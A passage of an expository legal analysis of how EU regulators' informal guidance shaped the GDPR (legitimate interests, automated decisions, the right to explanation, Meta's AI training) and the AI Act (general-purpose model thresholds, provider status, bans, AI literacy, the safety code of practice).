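Companies could now make the opposite mistake. *Latest Updates on The Legitimate Interest Ground for Processing Personal Data* (Li, 2024) said the judgment spread "a positive spirit" among businesses. A marketing manager who learned only that commercial interests can be legitimate might overlook the other two conditions. The Dutch state secretary for justice warned in a letter to parliament, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2024), that the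 ruling did not allow companies to use personal data as they pleased.

#### Five years of a mistaken reading

How much harm the guidance did is unclear. Zwenne and Tempelman (2025) argue in *AP moet haar uitleg van begrippen en regels uit de AVG consulteren* that for about five years everyone had to reckon with an untenable interpretation. They suggest that companies may have given up lawful activities, but they do not identify any or estimate the cost. Zwenne represents clients in cases against the regulator and Tempelman works for the Dutch employers' federation, so both have reasons to describe the harm as large.

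They also say that everyone except perhaps the regulator had long known the answer from earlier judgments. They have a point, since the EU's data protection authorities, including the Dutch one, had jointly accepted commercial interests in a 2014 opinion. But the Amsterdam judges evidently did not find the case law clear enough. When the Court of Justice sent them a new judgment against Meta in 2023 and asked whether they still needed an answer, they said they did.

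The Dutch parliament responded with the *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (Staatsblad, 2026). Since 1 September 2026, it has required the regulator to consult interested parties, where appropriate, before adopting policy rules on how to apply the GDPR or on its own enforcement, and to respond to what they say. *Gewijzigd amendement van het lid Krul* (Krul, 2025), the amendment that introduced this duty, gave the guidance on legitimate interests as an example of an interpretation important enough to need consultation. A company that asks the regulator for individual advice would normally get an answer without a consultation, because it needs to know quickly.

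This is a mild version of American notice and comment, and it might have helped. Trade associations would have objected to the 2019 reading. But the regulator kept that reading after the Commission and a district court rejected it, so comments from marketers might not have persuaded it either.

### Automated decisions and credit scores

Regulators were more successful with Article 22, which gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

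The wording of Article 22 leaves open whether it creates an ordinary right or a prohibition. If it is a right, a lender may let software reject applicants unless they object. If it is a prohibition, the lender must qualify for one of the exceptions before using the software this way. The second reading protects far more people, because most applicants have never heard of Article 22.

The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, chose the second reading in guidelines finalised in February 2018, three months before the GDPR applied. Under the guidelines, Article 22 is a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, later endorsed them. Some disagreed, including Luca Tosoni, who argued in the journal *International Data Privacy Law* in 2021 that Article 22 was better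 understood as a right to object.

In the guidelines, the authorities gave an example of a decision outside Article 22, in which a person decides on a loan with the help of an automatically produced profile. They added that a token human who routinely applies the computer's output does not count as human involvement. A bank could still conclude that it was safe as long as a loan officer made the final decision, and a credit agency could conclude that only the bank had to comply with Article 22.

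SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to banks and shops. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a person whom the court papers call OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but kept the details and weightings secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the commissioner.

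In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 for the first time. It confirmed the guidelines by holding that the article lays down a prohibition in principle, which individuals do not have to invoke.

The judges then went further than the authorities had. They held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's action counted as a decision. The applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score worked, and not from the agency, which did.

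The ruling does not ban credit scores. If a lender treats a score as a minor factor, the agency has not made a decision in this sense, and even a decisive score may fall under an exception. DataGuidance correctly reports that the prohibition applies only if the score plays a determining role, and that the German court still had to check whether German law contained a valid exception. The subtitle of the CJEU's own press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), is less precise. It says that scoring "is permitted only under certain conditions", without mentioning how much weight the lender gives the score.

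### The right to explanation

A person whom a computer has turned down will probably want to know why. Whether the GDPR entitles anyone to an answer became one of the best-known arguments about the regulation, and it began two years before the regulation applied. Three passages matter:

| Passage | What it gives a person after an automated decision |
|---|---|
| Recital 71 (not binding) | Safeguards that include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |
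| Article 22(3) (binding) | At least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision |
| Article 15(1)(h) (binding) | On request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences of the processing |

The word "explanation" appears only in the recital, which, as the cheese exporter's case showed, cannot create a duty by itself.

In June 2016, Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman presented a short paper at a machine learning workshop, saying that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation", under which people could ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. They relied on the provisions about meaningful information. They suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, for instance which features matter most. This would be difficult for complex models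 such as neural networks, and they saw the difficulty as an opportunity for research.

The phrase spread quickly, and interpretability researchers began to cite the GDPR as a reason for their work. Many had presumably never compared the recital with the articles.

#### The case against the right

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in December 2016 with a paper in whose title they stated that a right to explanation of automated decision-making "does not exist" in the GDPR. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a specific decision. A company can give the general explanation before or after a decision, but can explain a specific decision only after making it.

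They then argued that the binding text requires only the first kind of explanation. Article 22(3) lists three safeguards, and explanation is not one of them. The omission looked deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the article and the final compromise mentioned it only in the recital. In their view, Article 15 doesn't require explanations of individual decisions either. It uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must disclose when they collect data. No decision exists at that point, so the words must refer to the system in general.

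Wachter and her colleagues were not against the right. They wanted legislators to add one, and accepted that courts might develop it.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that the dispute had focused too much on the missing word. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if a person can use it, for example to contest a decision. People can also use Article 15 at any time, including after a decision. This seems the better argument about Article 15, since the same words can require different information once a company has made its decision.

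The data protection authorities' view was closer to Wachter's. In the same guidelines of February 2018, they wrote that Article 15 concerned the envisaged consequences of processing "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". A company that followed this advice could give every customer the same general description of its system.

#### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The case that settled much of the dispute began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The refusal followed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK asked the agency for an explanation, but the information it disclosed suggested that CK's credit was good, which seemed to make the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court held in 2019 that the agency had not provided meaningful information, and CK then spent years trying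 to have that judgment enforced.

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of the result it reached. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

The judges reasoned mainly from the law's purpose. Article 22(3) lets people contest an automated decision, which they cannot sensibly do without understanding the reasons for it. The judges also compared language versions. The English text requires "meaningful" information, while the French and Dutch texts require useful information, and information is useful only if it is relevant and understandable.

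The right covers only automated decisions that fall under Article 22, not every recommendation or ranking. A company does not have to hand over its algorithm, and the judges thought a complicated formula would not be a clear enough explanation anyway. If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

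The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could say, for example, that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €3,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell had proposed such "counterfactual explanations" in 2017 as something companies could offer whether or not the law required them.

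Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, and they correctly looked to the provisions on meaningful information. But they stated this as fact when it was only a plausible reading, and for more than eight years a company could deny the right with respectable legal support. Their critics correctly argued that the recital could not create the right by itself, but they underestimated what Article 15 required. EU legislators avoided a repeat of the dispute in the AI Act by expressly giving people, in Article 86, a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

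### Training AI on personal data

The tennis association's case matters to AI developers because most of them rely on point (f) too. A company that trains a language model on billions of web pages or social media posts cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in them for consent. It therefore argues that it has a legitimate interest in building the model, that it needs the data, and that the people concerned lose little.

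In the summer of 2024 Meta planned to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It paused after complaints and a request from the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position.

#### Opinion 28/2024

The Board replied on 17 December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, which deals with three matters.

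The Board first considered whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself. The Hamburg data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data. The Board disagreed that this was always true. It wrote that a model is anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting personal data used in training and the risk of ordinary queries producing such data are both insignificant. Regulators have to assess each model individually. The Board's informal reading had thus displaced Hamburg's within five months, without a court ruling.

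The Board then accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interests, provided they meet all three conditions. It listed circumstances that regulators should consider, such as where the data came from and whether people could reasonably expect this use. Safeguards can help a developer pass the balancing test. For example, the developer might replace names with codes, leave out certain websites, or let people object before training begins.

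Finally, the Board considered models that a developer had trained illegally. A company that uses someone else's model may have to check how the developer obtained the data. But if the finished model is anonymous, the earlier violation does not make its later use illegal under the GDPR.

An opinion of this kind does not bind companies or courts, but it has more force than an ordinary guideline. If a national authority does not follow it, Article 65 allows the Board to adopt a decision that binds the authority. The Board may have learned from cases like the Dutch one, and it avoided the same mistake by neither banning nor approving AI training in general. But a developer could read the whole opinion and still not know whether its own plan was legal.

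#### The Irish statement on Meta

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, and set 27 May as the starting date. On 21 May the Irish regulator said in a statement that Meta had made significant improvements in response to its recommendations, including clearer notices, a longer notice period, an easier objection form and measures to remove identifying details. The regulator asked Meta for a report, expected in October, on how well these safeguards worked, and said it would keep monitoring the company.

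In this statement, the regulator did not declare the training lawful or formally decide the complaints, and it kept the option of acting later. But a reader would reasonably take the statement as permission, because the responsible authority had examined the plan, described it as improved and let it start six days later. For Meta, the practical effect was much the same as approval. The chance of an inquiry by the main regulator, p in the decision model above, had just fallen sharply.

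The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had already asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, two days after the Irish statement. It applied the three conditions itself instead of simply accepting the regulator's view:

- Meta's interest in developing its AI was legitimate.
- The court saw no less intrusive method that would have worked as well, since training needs very large amounts of data.
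- The balance favoured Meta, because it used only public posts, removed some identifiers and allowed users to object or make their posts private.

In the first important judgment on the question, the judges drew on one informal text, the Board's opinion, and noted that their result agreed with another, the Irish regulator's assessment.

The ruling gives Meta only limited support, because the court decided in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination and without asking the Court of Justice for an interpretation. A full trial could reach a different result. The necessity finding is also open to question, because in the tennis case the Court of Justice suggested that the association could simply ask its members. Meta can contact its users too, although it cannot easily contact the other people who appear in their posts. Refusing urgent relief also has lasting effects, because a person's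 data is difficult to remove from a model after training.

The AI Omnibus of July 2026 did not settle the question because it amended the AI Act and did not change the GDPR's grounds for processing personal data. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would add an article to the GDPR confirming that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. If Parliament and the Council adopt it, one part of the Board's opinion will become binding law. Developers would still have to show that their use of the data was necessary and, under the existing balancing test, that it did not override people's rights.

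### How long the answers took

The table counts the time from the publication of each reading to the judgment that tested it.

| Reading | Direction of error | Years until the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie walls are never allowed (CNIL, 2019) | Too strict for guidance; substance left open | 1 |
| A purely commercial interest is never legitimate (Dutch regulator, 2019) | Too strict | 5 |
| Article 22 is a prohibition (EU authorities, 2018) | None | 6 |
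| The GDPR creates a right to explanation (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) | Partly confirmed | Almost 9 |
| Article 15 does not require an explanation of a particular decision (EU authorities, 2018) | Too lenient | 7 |
| Meta's training could start (Irish regulator, 2025) | Unknown; one court agreed in urgent proceedings | 2 days |

The French correction was fast because trade associations could challenge the guidelines directly. In the Netherlands, the question reached the courts through fines. A district court rejected the regulator's view after one year, but the regulator kept defending it for almost four more years.

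These cases are a skewed sample of GDPR guidance. Lawyers seldom litigate a reading that everyone accepts, so a list of judgments makes guidance look less reliable than it is. The list also leaves out mistaken readings that cost less to follow than to challenge in court. Companies with lawyers are more likely to challenge a strict reading than individuals are to challenge a lenient one. The rulings on credit scores and explanations exist only because two people persisted for years, one after a lender refused a loan and the other after a phone company refused a €10 contract. The two overly strict readings in the table therefore do not show that regulators usually read the GDPR too strictly.

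## How Commission guidelines and FAQs set the reach of the AI Act

Courts took between one and nine years to rule on the main disputed readings of the GDPR, and they have had little chance to interpret the AI Act. A company that wants to know whether the Act covers it therefore usually turns to the European Commission's view. That view matters most for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on their providers. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (paragraph 9).

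Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the guidelines provided "legal certainty", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The guidelines make it easier to predict how the Commission will act, but not how a court will rule.

### When a model is general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do, but the Commission's test relies mostly on the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (basic calculations).

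| | Article 3(63) (binding) | Commission guidelines (informal) |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video |
| What a developer must find out | How broad the model's abilities are | How much computing the training took, and what the model produces |
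| Exceptions | Models used for research, development or prototyping before release | Any model whose real abilities clearly don't match the result of the test |

The Commission said it could not list every ability that makes a model general, and that many developers needed a test they could easily apply. It used training compute, which reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it learned from. The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for ability and says it may change its approach. It added the type of output because a model that handles language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, unlike a model that only plays chess.

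The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks.

According to Orrick's comparison of the two versions, the Commission's consultation draft had a "rebuttable presumption" at 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which the final text replaced with an "indicative criterion" at 10<sup>23</sup>. The softer wording suits guidelines, which cannot create legal presumptions. The Commission raised the threshold because the smaller models among its reference examples came from universities and non-profits that had trained them only for research.

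The higher threshold leaves out some commercial models, however. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 2 7B, which Meta released for commercial use in 2023, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from about 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 8.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

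That is just under the threshold. Yet in recital 98 the legislators wrote that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should be considered general. The Commission says that 10<sup>23</sup> operations corresponds to a model of about that size. But a billion-parameter model reaches that figure only if its developer trains it on around 17 trillion tokens, far more data than Meta used. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the eight reference models in the final guidelines range from 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so at least one also falls below the threshold.

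The output condition may exclude more dangerous models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses ESM3, a protein-generating model trained with about ten times the threshold compute. If "generate language" means human language, ESM3 does not meet the Commission's test. The exception for models with broad abilities could still cover it, but applying that exception requires arguing about what the model can do, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. For most large language models, the guidelines only make the article more specific, but they probably narrow it for small commercial models and powerful scientific ones.

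#### How an indication became a definition

Summaries of the test left out most of these qualifications, and the Commission was among the first to drop them. Its news item on the guidelines says a model "is considered to be" general-purpose if it exceeds the threshold and produces the right type of output, and mentions no exceptions. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), on the widely used reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, says a general-purpose model "is defined as" one above the compute figure.

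A Commission spokesperson was more careful, telling reporters that such a model would be "indicatively considered" general-purpose, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission also kept the exceptions in its FAQ, where it wrote that the test is "not an absolute rule". The Hugging Face user who treated 10<sup>23</sup> as the Act's own threshold could have picked up the mistake from several reputable pages.

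### The threshold in the Act itself

Readers can easily confuse the Commission's numbers with the binding threshold in Article 51(2). There, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must meet the extra safety duties.

| Figure | Source | Effect |
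|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> operations, plus type of output | Guidelines | Indicates that a model is general-purpose |
| One third of the original model's compute | Guidelines | Indicates that someone who modifies a model has become its provider |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Article 51(2) | Creates a legal presumption of high-impact capabilities |

A provider whose model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it knows the model will reach that figure. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can change this figure only through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block, but it can revise the other two figures by publishing a new version of the guidelines.

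The guidelines influence how the binding threshold works. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run begins and to notify the Commission then if the estimate reaches the threshold. It also rejects the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because the provider has added safeguards. In the Commission's view, safeguards are part of how a provider complies with its duties and do not exempt it from them.

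### Who counts as the provider

Many European companies adapt models that others have built. The legislators accepted in recital 97 that modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider.

According to the Commission, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider only if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification is an indication of such a difference.

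Suppose a software company fine-tunes an open model (trains it further for a particular purpose) on 1 billion tokens of its own customer-service records. The model has 8 billion parameters and was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens.

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (15 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- One third of that: 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
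- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>9</sup> = 4.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

The company is below the threshold by a factor of 5,000. It would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, equal to a third of the original training data.

If the company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original training took, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> if the original model poses systemic risk. In this example the threshold would drop to about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or 700 billion tokens, which is stricter, but the company would still be far below it.

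A company whose modification meets the test has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the company also takes on the safety duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently qualify and said the test was mainly meant for the future.

#### Small changes with large effects

The Commission set a high threshold mainly to protect businesses. Its spokesperson told The Stack that companies making a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with all of a provider's duties. A threshold relative to the original model also treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model.

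Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can remove much of a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative from the scholars Hacker and Holweg, who sort modifications by type. They treat system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. Substantial changes include major fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards). Their approach would catch some dangerous changes that use little compute. It would also produce more disputes, because companies would have to agree on what counts as minor.

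The guidelines leave some room for this concern, because the test is a significant change in systemic risk and the one-third figure is only an indication. The European Commission FAQ omits that test and says companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A developer who removes a model's safeguards could read this as a promise that the Commission will not treat them as a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, keeps the test but says a significant change will "generally be presumed" above one third, which restores the kind of presumption the Commission had dropped.

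On modifications, the guidelines probably narrow the group of providers, and the FAQ narrows it further. The original provider of a model with systemic risk must still assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. This offers limited protection once anyone can download the model, because the provider no longer controls what people do with it.

#### Where the guidelines widen the Act

Other parts of the same guidelines extend the Act's reach. A provider's duties begin when it places a model on the EU market, which the Act defines as supplying it there for the first time for distribution or use in the course of business. The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it only internally, if this use is essential for a product or service the company provides to others or affects people's rights.

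A developer could object that using its own model internally supplies nothing to anyone. The Commission can point to recital 97, which exempts purely internal use only if it is not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and does not affect people's rights. But recitals are not binding, so the Commission's reading would be open to challenge. The question matters for safety because a developer may use a powerful model internally well before selling access to it.

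The Commission also reads the exemption for open-source models strictly. In its view, a licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence may still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU when it distributes its model, and a European firm builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the Commission also treats that firm as the model's provider. The firm may then have duties for a model whose training it knows very little about.

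### What counts as an AI system

A company whose software is not an AI system can ignore almost the whole Act. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. In recital 12, the legislators distinguished AI systems from simpler traditional software and from programs that only follow rules written by people.

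In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition, the Commission left out four groups of systems:

- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation
- basic data processing, such as sorting a database
- classical heuristics, for instance a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions with hand-written rules
- simple predictions, such as a forecast based on a historical average

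Few people would call a historical average artificial intelligence. The explanation of the first group is more difficult, because the Commission gives "linear or logistic regression" as examples of established optimisation methods. Both are basic techniques for learning a relationship from data. Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower failing to repay, and lenders and credit agencies have used it for decades.

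If the Commission meant to exclude all logistic regression, a lender could avoid the high-risk duties for credit scoring by choosing an older method, even though a rejected applicant would be no better off. But the passage can also be read as excluding only software used to speed up or approximate such calculations, so a lender that relied on the broader reading would be taking a considerable risk. The GDPR would still apply to the score, as the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA.

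Anticipating this problem, European Digital Rights and other civil society groups asked the Commission in January 2025 to state that comparatively simple systems fall within the definition, because software does not have to be complicated to harm people. The Commission excluded some systems because they can infer only narrowly, with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. But Article 3(1) does not require any particular amount of inference, so the guidelines seem to narrow the article by adding a condition, much as the IRS did with its "major expenditure" test. The Commission did write that no automatic decision was possible and that each system needed its own assessment.

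### One ban, read narrowly and broadly

The Commission published separate guidelines on prohibited practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The exact limits of the bans matter because a company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In the guidelines, the Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education broadly in some respects and narrowly in others.

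Article 5(1)(f) covers AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and doesn't mention what kind of data they use. The Commission nevertheless limited the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The ban would therefore cover an employer that analyses how staff type to find out who is unhappy, but not one that analyses the wording of their messages for the same purpose.

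The Commission argued that the ban should match the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", which does refer to biometric data. That is a reasonable way to keep the Act consistent. A counterargument is that the legislators used the defined term in Article 50 but worded the ban differently. Workers may also find it just as intrusive when software judges their mood from their writing as from biometric data.

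The Commission interpreted "workplace" much more broadly, to include recruitment, so an employer may not use software to read a candidate's emotions in a video interview. The legislators' concern about the imbalance of power between employers and workers supports this reading, since an applicant is usually in an even weaker position than an employee. The Commission also interpreted the ban's exception for safety uses narrowly, excluding general monitoring of stress or burnout.

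### AI literacy before and after the Omnibus

Article 4 on AI literacy needed a different kind of explanation, because it clearly covers almost everyone and leaves open only how much they have to do. The Commission's Q&A of May 2025 gave organisations a sequence to work through. According to the National Law Review, they should:

1. make sure that people in the organisation generally understand what AI is, how it works, which AI they use, and what its opportunities and dangers are
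2. consider whether the organisation develops AI systems or only uses them
3. consider the risks of those systems and what staff need to know about them
4. design their literacy measures on that basis, taking into account what different staff already know

Most managers probably wanted to know whether they must provide training. In the version on the website of AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, the Commission answers that this "depends" on the steps above, but that asking staff to read a system's instructions may often not be enough. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* restated this as a requirement "to train anyone directly dealing with AI". That is sensible advice for many employers, but it is firmer than what the Commission wrote.

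The Q&A mostly spelled out what the old article required, although the European Commission again wrote "should" where the article had "shall". The Commission also suggested that the "other persons" whose literacy an organisation must consider could include contractors and even clients, though the article mentions only people who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty on companies and to have the Commission and the member states encourage AI literacy instead. In the AI Omnibus, Parliament and the Council kept the duty but softened it. The new text, which *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces, also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states meet, to adopt recommendations. A binding rule now requires EU bodies to produce informal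 explanations of it. This should help small firms, but it also makes them less likely to read the article itself.

Some vendor pages were wrong even about the old duty. Annexa's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI literacy* says that Article 99(4) punishes violations of Article 4 with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1.5 per cent of turnover. The maximum in Article 99(4) is actually €15 million or 3 per cent, and the provisions it covers do not include Article 4.

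A summary doesn't have to replace the binding text. Three days after the Omnibus took effect, the law firm Osborne Clarke published the *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the amendments marked, so readers could see the old and new wording together.

### Guidance that comes late

Companies often needed the Commission's explanations before the Commission had finished them.

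| Duty | Applies from | Commission's text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Guidelines, 4 February 2025 | 2 days late |
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Q&A, 7 May 2025 | 3 months late |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Guidelines, 18 July 2025 | 15 days ahead |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Guidelines, 20 July 2026 | 13 days ahead |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Draft, 19 May 2026 | Final text due by the end of 2026 |

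#### High-risk systems

The Commission missed a binding deadline for the high-risk guidelines. Article 6(5) required it to publish them by 2 February 2026, with a comprehensive list of examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, as Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* reported. The draft came out 15 weeks late, when companies still expected the high-risk duties to apply that August. The Omnibus later postponed those duties.

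For those 15 weeks companies had the article, the Act's list of high-risk uses, and interpretations of both by law firms, vendors and compliance checkers. After that they also had the draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, advises companies to apply the draft now and to keep "a reasoned file" if they classify a system differently. The advice is prudent, but it gives a consultation document nearly the effect of a legal presumption. The law firm Gowling WLG similarly told clients that Article 6 had not changed but that the draft was the clearest indication of how regulators would enforce it.

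The draft's status became less clear as others described it. Malta's data protection authority (IDPC) titled its notice *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but the notice begins by saying that the Commission "issued guidelines". *Issue 6* of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded says the guidelines are non-binding "because" they are a draft, which is the wrong reason and suggests that the final version will bind companies. The disclaimer of binding force in paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) has nothing to do with the draft stage, and the Commission's final guidelines on other subjects contain the same disclaimer.

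At the start of December 2026, the guidelines on high-risk AI systems were still not final. The Commission had extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. It says they are meant to help companies and national authorities apply Article 6 uniformly. Formally, they only specify how the article applies, through examples that the Commission does not consider exhaustive. But a company that finds its type of software among the examples of systems that are not high-risk will probably not check any further, so each of these examples could work like an exemption.

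The European Commission offers the general principles and the two sets of examples in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as separate downloads, so that people interested in one area need not read the whole document. An employer could therefore read the examples on hiring without seeing the general principles or the paragraph explaining that the guidance is not binding.

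#### Transparency

The transparency guidelines came without such a postponement. Article 50, which also requires companies to label deepfakes, leaves several points open, such as when it is "obvious" that a person is talking to a machine. On the day the guidelines came out, Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that they are meant to clarify these points and help people recognise AI.

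Thirteen days is enough time to reword a chatbot's greeting, but hardly enough to redesign how a product marks every image it generates. Companies that started earlier had to work from the May draft. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, legislators gave providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to meet the duty to mark AI-generated content.

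Law firms soon described the guidelines as more final than they were. Mayer Brown (2026) told clients that the Commission had "adopted its final Guidelines" on 20 July, when it had approved only the content and left formal adoption for later. The same alert dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, a year after they appeared. Because of that error, a developer already following them might look for a new version.

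## How a voluntary code stands in for the AI Act's safety duties

The Commission's guidelines help a company find out whether it is the provider of a general-purpose model. If the model also poses systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act adds four safety duties. The text, which Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, fits on half a page. A provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
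- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how good the security has to be. The legislators left these details to a code of practice, and the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write it. According to the European Commission's Q&A on the code, the process began in July 2024 and had more than 1,400 participants. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

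Only one of the code's three chapters concerns Article 55. That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), is 40 pages long and contains ten commitments for the companies that have signed it.

### The four duties in the Act and in the code

| Duty in Article 55(1) | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Rigorous tests that others can reproduce, by qualified teams with enough time (at least 20 business days in most cases), and further tests by outside evaluators, with exceptions |
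| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A written safety framework with measurable risk levels, a report to the AI Office on each model, and no release unless the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days, then regular updates |
| Ensure adequate cybersecurity | Protection against insiders and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million |

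On most points the code is more demanding than a lenient reading of Article 55. The article does not mention outside evaluators, and recital 114 accepts either internal or external testing. The article also does not expressly forbid a company from releasing a model whose risks it considers too high, although the duty to mitigate those risks arguably implies this. Signatories to the code promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

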